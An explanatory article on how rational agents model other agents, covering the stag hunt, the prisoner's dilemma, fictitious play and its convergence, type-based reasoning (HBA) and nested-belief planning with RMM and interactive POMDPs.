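# Explicit models of other agents in the design of rational agents

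## What it means for an agent to model another agent

In artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a poker program. Most agents share their surroundings with others, so the result of an action depends partly on what the others do. When a self-driving car pulls out at a junction, for example, the outcome depends on whether the oncoming driver brakes. To choose well, the car has to anticipate what that driver will do. One way to design such a system is to include a model of another agent, a component that predicts that agent's behavior and passes its predictions to the part of the system that chooses actions.

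*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, defines a model as a function that takes part of the observed interaction history, such as the actions the other agent took in various situations, and predicts some property of that agent. The property could be its next action, its class of behaviour (such as "defensive" or "aggressive"), or its goal. The model need not resemble a mind, so a table of how often drivers have braked at a particular junction qualifies. Many researchers still speak of "opponent modelling" even when the other agent is a partner, because much of the early work dealt with chess and other competitive games.

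How an agent uses a model of another agent depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts the other agent's actions, the agent can use those predictions directly in planning. If it predicts the other agent's class, the agent can select a strategy, prepared in advance, that works well against agents of that class.

### From a prediction to a choice

Decision theory uses expected utility to turn predictions into choices. A utility is a number recording how much an agent wants an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The stag hunt, a game that originates in a story by Rousseau, is a simple example. Two hunters choose separately between stag and hare. In the version Skyrms (2001) analyses in *The Stag Hunt*, a hunter who goes after stag gets 4 if the other does the same and 0 if not, while one who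 goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

Let p be the probability that the other hunter goes for the stag. Hunting stag then has an expected utility of 4p and hunting hare has 3, so stag is the better choice only if p is above 0.75. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets p at 0.5, expects 2 from the stag and should take the hare. If p rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the right action changes from hare to stag, even though the hunter's preferences and the rules of the game stay the same. An error in the prediction matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 0.75. A model that outputs 0.95 when the true probability is 0.8 still leads the hunter to the right choice, but one that outputs 0.8 when the true probability is 0.5 leads the hunter to take an expected 2 over a certain 3.

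Some vocabulary from game theory is needed here. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to probabilities over its actions. A best response is the policy with the highest expected utility against a given prediction of how the others will behave, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, each of which is a best response to the others. The stag hunt has an equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare. (It also has a third, in which each hunts stag with probability exactly 0.75 and so leaves the other indifferent.)

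The value of a prediction depends on how the agents' interests relate. In a zero-sum setting, one agent's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, the standard example, two agents each show heads or tails, and one wins a coin if they match, the other if they differ. An agent that randomises evenly breaks even on average against any opponent, without a model. But if the other agent shows heads 60 percent of the time, an agent that wins on a match and has noticed the bias can always show heads and gain an average of 0.2 of a coin per round, at the risk of the other agent noticing in turn. The same choice arises in chess. Minimax, the dominant method for such games, prepares for the worst the other side could do and needs no model of the particular player. But real players have limitations, and Albrecht and Stone recount how researchers recognised that a program with knowledge of those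 limitations could get better results than minimax play.

In a common-interest setting, all agents assign the same value to each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the example of a pure coordination game, in which two people each receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Neither cares which match they reach, so each person's only problem is to anticipate the other's choice.

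A setting is mixed-motive when the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The stag hunt only just qualifies. Both hunters like catching the stag together best, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone goes hungry while the other eats hare. The most studied mixed-motive case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. These are the most common values in the literature, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*.

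In a single round of this game, a model of the other agent does not help an agent choose. If the other cooperates with probability q, defecting yields an expected 1 + q more than cooperating, which is positive for every q. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) shows, with slightly different payoffs, that repetition changes this. Suppose that each round leads to another with probability 0.6, and that agents choose between two policies: always defect, or cooperate until the other agent defects and then defect for good (a "trigger" policy). With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two trigger agents expect 7.5 each over the whole game, and two constant defectors expect 2.5 each. When a defector meets a trigger agent, the defector expects 6.5 and the trigger agent 1.5. The repeated dilemma is therefore a stag hunt, in which the trigger policy is better exactly when the other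 agent is more likely than not to follow it too, so an agent needs to predict the other's policy.

### Equilibrium or forecast

Computing a Nash equilibrium and playing one's own part in it does not, in general, remove the need to model other agents. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, give two reasons why this fails as a general method for controlling an agent. A game may have several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium policy doesn't specify what the agent should do if it believes the others will not play their parts. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes an oddity in the reasoning itself. One agent should play its part only if it believes the other will, the other only if it believes the first will, and so on. Aumann concedes that to many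 this sounds like a circular argument, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

The statistician Joseph Kadane and the decision theorist Patrick Larkey stated the opposing view most sharply. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey 1982, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) opens with a passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, insist on treating probability as long-run frequency rather than personal judgement. Kadane and Larkey argue instead that an agent should assign personal probabilities to the other agents' moves, as it would to anything else it is unsure of, and maximise expected utility given those probabilities. In a game played once, they argue, the only opinion that bears on an agent's decision is its opinion about what the other agent will do (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

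*Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* summarizes Kadane and Larkey as holding that no norm of rationality settles what opinion an agent should have about another agent. Whether the other agent is rational, and what it wants and believes, are empirical questions, which the agent should answer using whatever evidence it has. Agents who follow this advice strictly need not reach a Nash equilibrium or any other "solution" that game theory recommends.

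Harsanyi (1982), in a comment on *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this discards evidence. If the agents are rational and expect each other to be rational, that is an important fact about how they will behave, and the solution concepts are an attempt to work out what follows from it. Aumann made the related complaint that Kadane and Larkey ignored the fact that a rational agent has to consider how the other agents are reasoning about it.

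Aumann also showed what follows when agents start from the same prior probabilities, so that they disagree only where their information differs. If it is common knowledge that every agent maximises expected utility (all know it, all know that all know it, and so on), their play forms a correlated equilibrium, a generalisation of Nash equilibrium. They act as if a chance device had privately suggested an action to each agent, and no agent could gain by disobeying while the others obeyed.

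This argument depends heavily on the shared prior, and Aumann shows what can happen without it. In one of his zero-sum examples, each agent has one safe action and two risky ones. If both play safe, one agent wins 1 and the other loses 1. If both take risks, the row agent wins 9 when their choices match and loses 9 when they differ. Suppose the row agent is two-thirds confident of a match and the column agent is two-thirds confident of a mismatch. Both then maximise expected utility by taking risks, and each expects to win 3 because each expects to outguess the other, even though their winnings must add up to zero.

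In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) tried to rule out such cases without assuming a shared prior. They required that the agents' joint choices not give a sure profit to an outsider who bets against the whole group. The outcomes that meet this requirement are exactly those that have positive probability in some correlated equilibrium.

These replies leave most of the problem unsolved for someone designing an agent. The two stag hunt equilibria in which both hunters make the same choice are also correlated equilibria, so a hunter who accepts all of Aumann's assumptions still does not know whether p is above 0.75. In experiments that Skyrms describes, stag was the most frequent choice in the first round, although hare is the cautious one. When the game was repeated with changing partners, some groups settled on all stag and others on all hare, depending on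 their initial mix, so a newcomer could not have worked out from the payoffs alone which kind of group it had joined.

Harsanyi's point is much stronger where rationality narrows down what an agent will do. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, if the other agent is rational and cares only about its own payoff, it will defect. A designer can use that inference without assuming that the other agent is rational, by treating its rationality as one hypothesis among several. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the acts of other agents as "just facts about an uncertain world". On this view, their utilities matter only as information that helps to predict what they will do. *Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, a 1983 note on the exchange, proposed a similar compromise for bidding, using models in which both rational analysis and other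 factors influence competitors.

Aumann's complaint is harder to accommodate. The other hunter's behavior, unlike the weather, may depend on expectations about what the first hunter will do.

### Other agents as noise

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi agree with Kadane and Larkey that an agent should use all the information available to predict what the others will do, then choose its own action. They start from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single agent under uncertainty. A POMDP includes the states the world may be in, the actions open to the agent, and the observations it may receive. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, an observation function gives the probability of each observation, and a reward function represents what the agent wants.

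The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state, and revises it after each step. It first uses the transition function to predict how the state may have changed, then raises the probability of the states that make the new observation likely and lowers the rest. The belief summarises everything in the past that bears on the decision, so a policy here maps beliefs to actions. The best action has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards usually discounted.

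In the textbook example, an agent faces two doors. One hides a prize worth 10, and the other hides a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85 percent of the time. An agent with one move left should open a door only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the tiger is behind the other one.

When a second agent can also open doors, the simplest treatment keeps the POMDP's form and represents that agent as noise in the transition function. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version, either door opens by itself with probability 0.1 per turn. Growls are then less informative because the tiger may have moved between them. An agent that knows it is alone can be 97 percent sure of the tiger's position after hearing two growls from the left. With the noise included, it can be only about 95 percent sure, if opening a door puts the tiger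 behind either door at random.

That loss is small. The noise also never changes, which is a worse fault. Suppose a stag hunter assumes the other hunter has a fixed 50% chance of hunting stag. After a hundred rounds in which the other has hunted stag every time, this hunter still takes the hare, because the 50% chance is part of the fixed description of the world and no observation can revise it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) fixes this by moving models of the other agents into the hidden state, where the agent can learn about them as it learns about the tiger.

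### Explicit does not mean hand-built

An explicit model is a separate component that makes predictions about another agent for the decision procedure to use. An agent models others implicitly when it anticipates their behaviour without such a component. Its policy's weights and memory may have adapted to that behaviour, or it may choose among ready-made strategies, as in portfolio methods. People often confuse this distinction with the one between hand-written and learned components, and so associate "explicit" with hand-written rules about beliefs and goals, and "implicit" with neural networks.

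Whether an agent has an explicit model of another agent is independent of whether its method is learned or programmed. Albrecht and Stone describe agents that learn the other agent's decision rule during play, in the form of a finite automaton (a simple machine with a fixed set of internal states), and agents that recognise strategies using classifiers trained on recorded games. These learned models are explicit because each produces a prediction that another component uses. A large neural network that forecasts the other agent's next move for a planner is also a learned, explicit model. By contrast, a programmer can write the rule "cooperate first, then copy whatever the other agent did last" in a line or two. That rule responds to the other agent, often successfully, but doesn't forecast what it will do. Albrecht and Stone likewise treat methods that learn to coordinate without constructing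 models of the other agents as a separate part of multi-agent learning.

In borderline cases, whether an agent has an explicit model depends on whether the information passed between its components includes a prediction about the other agent. An agent that classifies the other as "aggressive" and looks up the matching strategy has an explicit model, since the label is a prediction. An agent that tries several strategies and keeps the one with the highest reward does not, even if it ends up playing the same strategy against the same agents. When an agent with an explicit model performs badly, its designer can compare the label, or a forecast of p = 0.8, with what the other agent did, and can replace the predictor without changing the planner. If the agent chooses strategies by reward alone, the designer can examine only the rewards.

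## Predicting behaviour from past play

In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, an agent records how often the other agent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities of the other agent's next action, and plays a best response to them. The stag hunter can correct its fixed 50 percent forecast just by counting the other hunter's past actions.

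An agent can make a forecast before the first round by starting its counts with a few imaginary observations. If it starts with α imaginary observations of an action, out of K in all, and then sees that action n times in t rounds, it forecasts the action with probability (α + n) / (K + t). Bayes' rule gives the same probability if the agent assumes that the other draws every action from the same unknown probabilities, and has a Dirichlet prior over them with the α's as its parameters. With two actions, one imaginary observation of each is equivalent to a uniform prior, according to the survey article *Belief Learning*. A stag hunter who starts this way puts p at 0.5 and hunts hare. After three rounds in which the other hunts stag, it puts p at 4/5 and switches to stag.

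If both hunters use the method, though, both start with hare, and p only falls. The lecture slides *learning equilibria* state that fictitious play never leaves a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's action is its only best response. So both hunters keep choosing hare, although either would have switched to stag with a partner who always hunted it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the method is called "fictitious" because each agent acts as if the others followed a fixed policy, when they are adapting too.

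### When counting converges

Even so, the recorded frequencies often approach the set of Nash equilibria. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that they do so in any two-agent zero-sum game. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, lists other classes of games with similar proofs, including games in which the agents' interests coincide and nondegenerate two-agent games in which one agent has only two actions.

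These theorems concern only the frequencies of actions. Two agents can repeat an obvious cycle while their long-run frequencies match an equilibrium, and neither can exploit the pattern because neither records the order of moves. The frequencies may also never settle on a single equilibrium. In one of Moon's examples, the row agent is in equilibrium as long as it plays its first action between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Moon proved that when an agent's equilibria fill a range like this, and each gives every action some probability, the agent never settles on any one of them if it starts with no observations.

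Fictitious play can also converge very slowly. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the duality gap in zero-sum games, which is the total the two agents could still gain by best-responding to each other's frequencies, shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds. Halving the gap would then take four times as many rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, refuted this with a ten-action game in which halving the gap takes about eight times as many. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed, with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and a computer-checked proof, that no rate 1/t^c with a fixed c > 0 holds for every zero-sum game. In one of their games, which has 76 actions, halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds. In potential games, where a single function tracks every agent's gain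 from switching actions, convergence is exponentially slow in the worst case, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts.

Slow convergence matters most to people who use fictitious play to compute equilibria. If the other agent draws its actions from fixed probabilities, the error in its recorded frequencies falls roughly as 1/√t in any game, where t is the number of rounds observed.

Outside the favourable classes of games, the counts may never settle. Lloyd Shapley published the standard counterexample in 1964. Each agent picks a number from 1 to 3. The row agent gets a payoff of 1 if the numbers match, and the column agent gets a payoff of 1 if its number is one higher than the row agent's, counting 1 as one higher than 3. In the only equilibrium, both agents choose each number a third of the time (*On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games*, 2024).

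Suppose both agents start on action 1. The column agent switches to 2, the row agent follows once it has seen enough 2s, the column agent then switches to 3, and so on through six pairs of actions. Each switch takes longer than the last because new observations must outweigh a growing number of old ones. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, ran the game and confirmed that the time between switches grows exponentially. Each agent forecasts a mixture of actions while the other repeats a single action for longer and longer stretches.

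The cycle is robust in that play starting near the equilibrium spirals away from it and towards the cycle, as Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) describe in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*. They also give an efficient test for whether a given cycle is stable, and point to a related three-agent game in which the payoffs on the cycle can be much better than those at the equilibrium.

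*On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) reports that the frequencies in Shapley's game do converge from some starting pairs. One such pair in the version above is row 1 with column 3. If ties are broken the right way, the agents then cycle through the three pairs in which both get 0. Their frequencies match the equilibrium exactly, but they earn nothing, whereas independent random choices would earn each of them an average of a third per round.

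Old observations are often discounted so that they count for less than recent ones. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) describes this variant as weighted fictitious play. Suppose the other hunter has gone for stag a hundred times and then switches to hare for good. With plain counts, p stays at or above 0.75 for another 33 rounds. If each observation loses a tenth of its weight per round, p drops below 0.75 after three. But the same discount makes the forecast overreact to short runs. If a partner hunts stag 85 percent of the time and p stands at 0.85, two hares in a row lower p to 0.69, and the hunter switches to hare even though stag is still the better choice. The best discount depends on how often the other agent really changes, which the hunter doesn't know. *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (2011) therefore adjusts the discount during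 play in response to the other agent's actions.

### Conditioning on the situation

Discounting does not help against an agent whose behaviour depends on the situation. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move, so it is completely predictable. But a fictitious player that cooperates at random half the time will see tit-for-tat cooperate about half the time, and will predict its next move no better than chance. The fictitious player can correct this by keeping two sets of counts, one for rounds after it cooperated itself and one for rounds after it defected.

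It is hard to know which parts of past play to condition on. A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so an agent that conditions on the last five rounds needs 4⁵ = 1,024 separate sets of counts, most of which will stay empty for a long time. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that choose what to condition on automatically. Chakraborty and Stone's method keeps counts for histories of several lengths and uses the shortest length whose predictions stay close to those of the longest. An agent can also avoid empty counts by filling them in before play. A poker program by Ganzfried and Sandholm first computes a Nash equilibrium and assumes that the other player follows it, then shifts its model towards the observed frequencies as it plays more hands.

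A finite automaton is a more compact model. Each internal state fixes an action, and the modelling agent's reply determines the next state. Tit-for-tat and the trigger policy need only two states each. A policy that forgives the first defection and permanently punishes the second needs three, and no table of recent rounds can reproduce it, because the first defection may have happened before the rounds in the table. In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, Carmel and Markovitch (1996) gave an algorithm that infers the other agent's automaton from its behaviour, and showed how to compute the best strategy against the inferred automaton. Whenever the other agent's behaviour departs from the current automaton's prediction, the algorithm revises the automaton, looking for the smallest one that fits all the behaviour seen so far.

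Finding the smallest automaton that fits the past play is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Some automata are also hard to learn however much computing power is available. In *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996) constructed an automaton for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with half its states in a cycle of normal play and half in a "punishment chain". One wrong move sends the learner into the chain, and it can get out only by playing a particular, randomly chosen sequence of moves. With 100 states, that sequence is 50 moves long, one of about 10¹⁵ possibilities. The learner is almost certain to enter the chain, because completing the normal cycle would require 50 correct guesses in a row.

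Mor and colleagues solved this problem by assuming that the other agent's automaton is the least complex one that can sustain a given pair of average payoffs. Such an automaton has a single cycle and a uniform punishment chain. Fewer than 24 million of these automata have 100 states, and their number grows only with the cube of the number of states, so a learner can tell them apart in polynomial time. The proof doesn't establish whether real agents are this simple, which is an empirical question.

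### A set of types

Type-based reasoning restricts the candidates in advance. It suits ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must work with partners it has never met and has no agreed protocol with. The agent has little time to count their past actions, so its designer supplies a set of types, each a complete rule that takes the history so far and returns a probability for every action. A type can be anything from a single line of code to a neural network, and it can learn. Designers may write the types by hand, generate them from the task description, or extract them from records of earlier partners.

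*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) presents the general algorithm, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses it in detail. HBA begins with a prior probability for each type. After every round, it multiplies each type's probability by the probability that type assigned to the observed action, then rescales the results to sum to 1. To choose its own action, it works through the possible continuations of the game, weighting each by its current beliefs and the types' predictions. These continuations include future belief updates, so an action's expected payoff already includes the value of what HBA would learn from it.

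In a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the modelling agent initially considers three types of opponent equally likely: always cooperate, tit-for-tat and always defect. Each type makes its intended move 95 percent of the time and the opposite move otherwise. Over three rounds, the modelling agent cooperates, defects, then cooperates, while the other agent cooperates twice, then defects.

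| After round | Agent | Other | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | C | C | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.026 |
| 2 | D | C | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.001 |
| 3 | C | D | 0.050 | 0.948 | 0.003 |

Two cooperative moves almost rule out constant defection, but they cannot separate the other two types, which both prescribe cooperation in those rounds. In round 3, tit-for-tat calls for copying the agent's defection, so it gives D a probability of 0.95, while always cooperate gives it 0.05. Observing D therefore moves the odds from even to 19 to 1 in favour of tit-for-tat. If the agent had cooperated throughout, the two types would have made the same predictions in every round, so no amount of evidence could have separated them.

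The difference matters once the agent plans. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that looks only one round ahead always defects. An agent that looks two rounds ahead will defect in the second of those rounds anyway, so it only has to decide about the first. Cooperating in the first round lowers its expected payoff there by 1 + q, where q is the probability that the other agent cooperates in that round. If the other agent is playing tit-for-tat, cooperating also raises the chance that it cooperates in the next round from 0.05 to 0.95, which adds 3.6 to the expected payoff of that round. So the agent should cooperate when 3.6 times the probability of tit-for-tat exceeds 1 + q. Before round 2 the two values are 1.75 and 1.93, and the agent defects. Before round 3 they are 1.80 and 1.50, since the agent's own defection has made a cooperative reply less likely, and the agent cooperates.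 Before round 4 they are 3.41 and 1.95, and it cooperates again. From round 2 on, the planner therefore makes the same moves as in the table, and it made the defection that identified the other agent only because defecting had the higher expected payoff.

### When the beliefs become correct

Albrecht and colleagues prove that if the other agent keeps one type throughout, that type is in the set, and every type starts with a positive probability, HBA's predictions of future play become as accurate as one likes. The theorem extends a result by Kalai and Lehrer from repeated games to games in which the surroundings change as well. (Whether two agents that both reason this way can each have the other in its set is a harder question.)

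An agent can predict another player's behaviour accurately without identifying that player's type. In one example, the other player is one of two types. Both cooperate until the agent defects, then switch to permanent defection with a probability per round of 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. After the switch, both types always defect, so later observations cannot help the agent identify the type.

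Multiplying probabilities gives wrong beliefs if the other agent changes type. Suppose it draws a new type every round, with equal chances of one that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once both actions have appeared, both types have probability zero and the beliefs are undefined. Allowing for a 5 percent error rate avoids the zeros but leaves the beliefs far too confident. If A has occurred just twice more often than B, the odds in favour of the first type are 361 to 1, even though the two types are equally likely in every round.

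Albrecht and colleagues' alternative is to add up the probabilities that each type gave to the observed actions, instead of multiplying them. This recovers the even split but introduces another error. If the other agent always plays A, and the set also includes a type that plays A and B at random, the sum gives the two types probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 however long play continues, because the random type gives every action a probability of 1/2. The sum is guaranteed to reach the right proportions only if the types eventually stop overlapping and stop randomising. A third version also captures dependence between several agents' types, such as two partners who never play the same role, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents.

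None of these rules is best everywhere, so the designer has to decide in advance whether the other agent is likely to change. In experiments against people, HBA's developers assumed that they might switch between several simple types. *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025) still lists changing environments among the open challenges for modelling other agents.

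Albrecht and colleagues tested how much the prior affects HBA's payoffs by running HBA on all 78 distinct two-by-two games in which each agent strictly ranks the four outcomes. They gave HBA ten types, always including the true one, and compared ten ways of setting the prior. The choice of prior made significant differences to HBA's payoffs, including in games of 10,000 rounds, even though HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds and in most cases in under 20. The prior influences HBA's first few moves, the other agent reacts to those moves, and play can then follow a different course long after HBA's beliefs have become correct.

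Looking further ahead reduced the effect in some games and increased it in others. A prior that favoured the types against which HBA could earn most gave it consistently higher payoffs than a uniform prior. Favouring a random half of the types made no consistent difference, so the gain did not come merely from concentrating on fewer types. The paper compares the successful prior to optimism, because HBA starts by playing as if its partner were one of the favoured types and quickly corrects itself if it isn't. This correction depends on the true type being in the set, as it always was here.

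### When the true type is missing

In the three-type example, suppose that the other agent follows the trigger policy, which is not in the set. In the first three rounds it would play C, C, D, as in the table, and the agent would be 95 percent confident of tit-for-tat. The trigger policy will now defect forever, whereas tit-for-tat would return to cooperation after the agent cooperated. If the agent keeps cooperating and sees three more defections, it becomes about 95 percent confident of always defect. This belief is also false, but it predicts the other agent's moves correctly from then on.

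The probabilities always add up to 1, so they only rank the types against each other and don't show whether a type is missing.

The harm done by a missing type depends on the task. Albrecht and colleagues describe an agent that must choose the same action as a partner who alternates left, right, left, right. If the set contains "always right" and "left, right, right", both types are wrong about half the time, but they agree on the second round and the agent succeeds there. If the set contains only "right, left, right, left", the agent chooses the wrong side every time and never finishes, though it always expects to succeed on the next attempt. They suggest adding a model that learns from scratch, which the agent will gradually come to rely on if the ready-made types keep failing. They also show that a designer who knows the true types can use standard verification software to check in advance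 whether a given set lets the agent finish as reliably as it would if it knew those types.

During play, an agent can test its model against the actions it has observed. Albrecht and colleagues' test samples sequences of actions from the model and scores how well each fits the model's predictions. It then scores the real sequence in the same way, and rejects the model if the model would very rarely produce a fit that poor. Counting errors is a simpler test of the same kind. After six rounds against the trigger policy, tit-for-tat fits the observed actions only if three of them were errors. At a 5 percent error rate, three or more errors in six rounds have a probability of about 0.002, so a test at the 1 percent level rejects tit-for-tat. Always defect requires only two errors, and two or more have a probability of about 0.03, so the test does not reject it.

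In the first experiment, both agents followed random sequences of action probabilities for 10,000 rounds, and the hypothesis about the other agent was correct in half of the 1,000 runs. With suitable scores, the test was right almost 100 percent of the time, even with 20 actions. Fifty imaginary sequences were enough, and each update took less than 10 milliseconds. A score based only on overall action frequencies did very badly at rejecting wrong models, because any two such random behaviours use every action equally often in the long run. Fictitious play has the same weakness, since it also relies on those frequencies.

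The test seldom rejected a correct model of agents that react to the modelling agent's actions, but it often failed to reject a wrong one. More data did not help, because many of the wrong models differed from the true behaviour only in situations that never came up, just as tit-for-tat and constant cooperation differ only after a defection. When the experimenters made the modelling agent act at random, more of those situations occurred and the test rejected many more of the wrong models, though it still failed to reject many that were neural networks. Random play, however, lowers the agent's payoff. An agent that rejects its model can try a new set of types or switch to the policy with the best worst-case payoff.

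## Planning with nested beliefs about other agents

A subintentional model, such as a table of counts or a finite automaton, predicts another agent's behaviour without ascribing beliefs or preferences to it. Counts of past actions give no forecast for a situation that has never come up. For example, a car that has recorded how often drivers brake at one junction has no figure for the next one. An intentional model can make a prediction in a new situation. It ascribes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the other agent, and predicts the action the agent would choose given those beliefs and preferences. If the car assumes that drivers want to avoid a crash, it can predict at any junction that an oncoming driver who has seen it will brake and that one who hasn't will keep going.

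But the driver may also be predicting the car. A driver who expects the car to wait has no reason to brake, so the car's model of the driver should include the driver's model of the car, which may include another model of the driver. In the Recursive Modeling Method (RMM), Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee stop this nesting at a finite depth. The agent sets out its own payoffs, the payoffs it thinks the other agent has, the payoffs it thinks the other agent ascribes to it, and so on. Where its information runs out, it assumes every action is equally likely, then works back up through the levels to choose its own action.

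In the stag hunt, a hunter at the bottom of this structure puts the chance that the other hunter goes for the stag at 0.5, and so takes the hare. A hunter who models that hunter also takes the hare, as does every hunter at a higher level. If the hunter at the bottom put the chance at 0.8 instead, they would all go for the stag. The assumption at the bottom decides the outcome of this game, however many levels are added.

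RMM does not include learning about the other agent over time or planning several steps ahead. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi added both in the I-POMDP.

### Models inside the hidden state

An I-POMDP describes the decision problem of an agent, i, that shares its environment with another agent, j, though the definition extends to more than two agents. The hidden state, called an interactive state, pairs a physical state, such as the position of the tiger, with a model of j. Agent i assigns probabilities to these pairs, so its beliefs about the world and about j can depend on each other. For instance, i can believe that j probably knows where the tiger is, even if i does not.

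The models of j may be subintentional, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention fictitious play, finite automata and the no-information model from RMM as examples. An intentional model consists of a belief and a "frame", which contains j's possible actions and observations, its transition, observation and reward functions, and the way it weighs future rewards. To predict j's action, i solves j's decision problem, then assigns equal probability to each of the best actions and zero to the rest. An agent modelled this way can have false beliefs about the world, but it always chooses an action that is best given those beliefs.

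Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi treat two assumptions as part of what makes agents autonomous. First, no agent's actions directly change another agent's model, so agent i can influence agent j only by changing something that j may observe. Second, no agent directly observes another agent's model, so i has to infer j's beliefs from their effects. The second assumption fails for programs that can read each other's source code.

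After each step, i must revise its probabilities without knowing for certain what j did or observed. Let B(s, b) be the probability that i gives to physical state s together with belief b of agent j, and suppose that i knows j's frame. The new probability of a pair (s′, b′) is then

B′(s′, b′) = β Σ B(s, b) · Pr(aⱼ | b) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) · Pr(oⱼ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) · U(b′ | b, aⱼ, oⱼ) · Pr(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ)

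The sum runs over all earlier pairs (s, b), all actions aⱼ that j may have taken and all observations oⱼ that it may have received. The terms work as follows:

- B(s, b) is i's old probability for the earlier pair.
- Pr(aⱼ | b) is the probability that j chooses aⱼ when its belief is b, which i finds by solving j's decision problem.
- T is the probability that the two agents' actions together turn s into s′.
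- Pr(oⱼ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) is the probability that j then observes oⱼ.
- U is 1 if that action and observation would take j from belief b to belief b′, and 0 otherwise.
- Pr(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) corrects the prediction by the probability of what i itself observed, and β rescales the results to sum to 1.

U makes the update nested when j has beliefs about i, because computing b′ then requires running j's own version of this update, which contains an update for i, and so on. For a subintentional model, i only has to add oⱼ to the model's record of what j has observed.

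Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that the resulting belief summarises everything in i's past observations that is relevant to its decision, as in a POMDP. Planning also works as in a POMDP, except that i averages its rewards over the actions it predicts for j.

### Building the levels from the bottom

With unlimited nesting, a program could approach the correct beliefs and plans but never reach them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the nesting up from the bottom. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other agent as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about the other agent's level-0 and subintentional models. A level-2 agent's beliefs also cover level-1 models, and so on.

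The calculation starts at level 0, where solving the POMDPs gives probabilities for the agents' actions. With those probabilities fixed, each level-1 problem also becomes a POMDP, and its solution gives the action probabilities needed at level 2.

Two useful properties of POMDPs hold at every finite level of nesting. First, value iteration, the standard algorithm, still converges to a unique solution. It computes how much each belief is worth with one step left, then with two, and so on, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, 22 rounds cut the error to less than a tenth of its initial size. Second, the value function is piecewise linear and convex. The expected payoff of any fixed plan is an average over interactive states, weighted by the agent's probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities, and the agent picks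 whichever plan is best at its current belief. A program can therefore store a set of plans instead of a separate value for each of infinitely many beliefs.

If there are at most M models at each level, a level-l agent has to solve on the order of Mˡ POMDPs, so the number grows exponentially with the level of nesting. With ten models per level, that is about ten POMDPs at level 1 and about a thousand at level 3. Each POMDP is also hard to solve. Planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and planning over an unlimited number of steps is undecidable.

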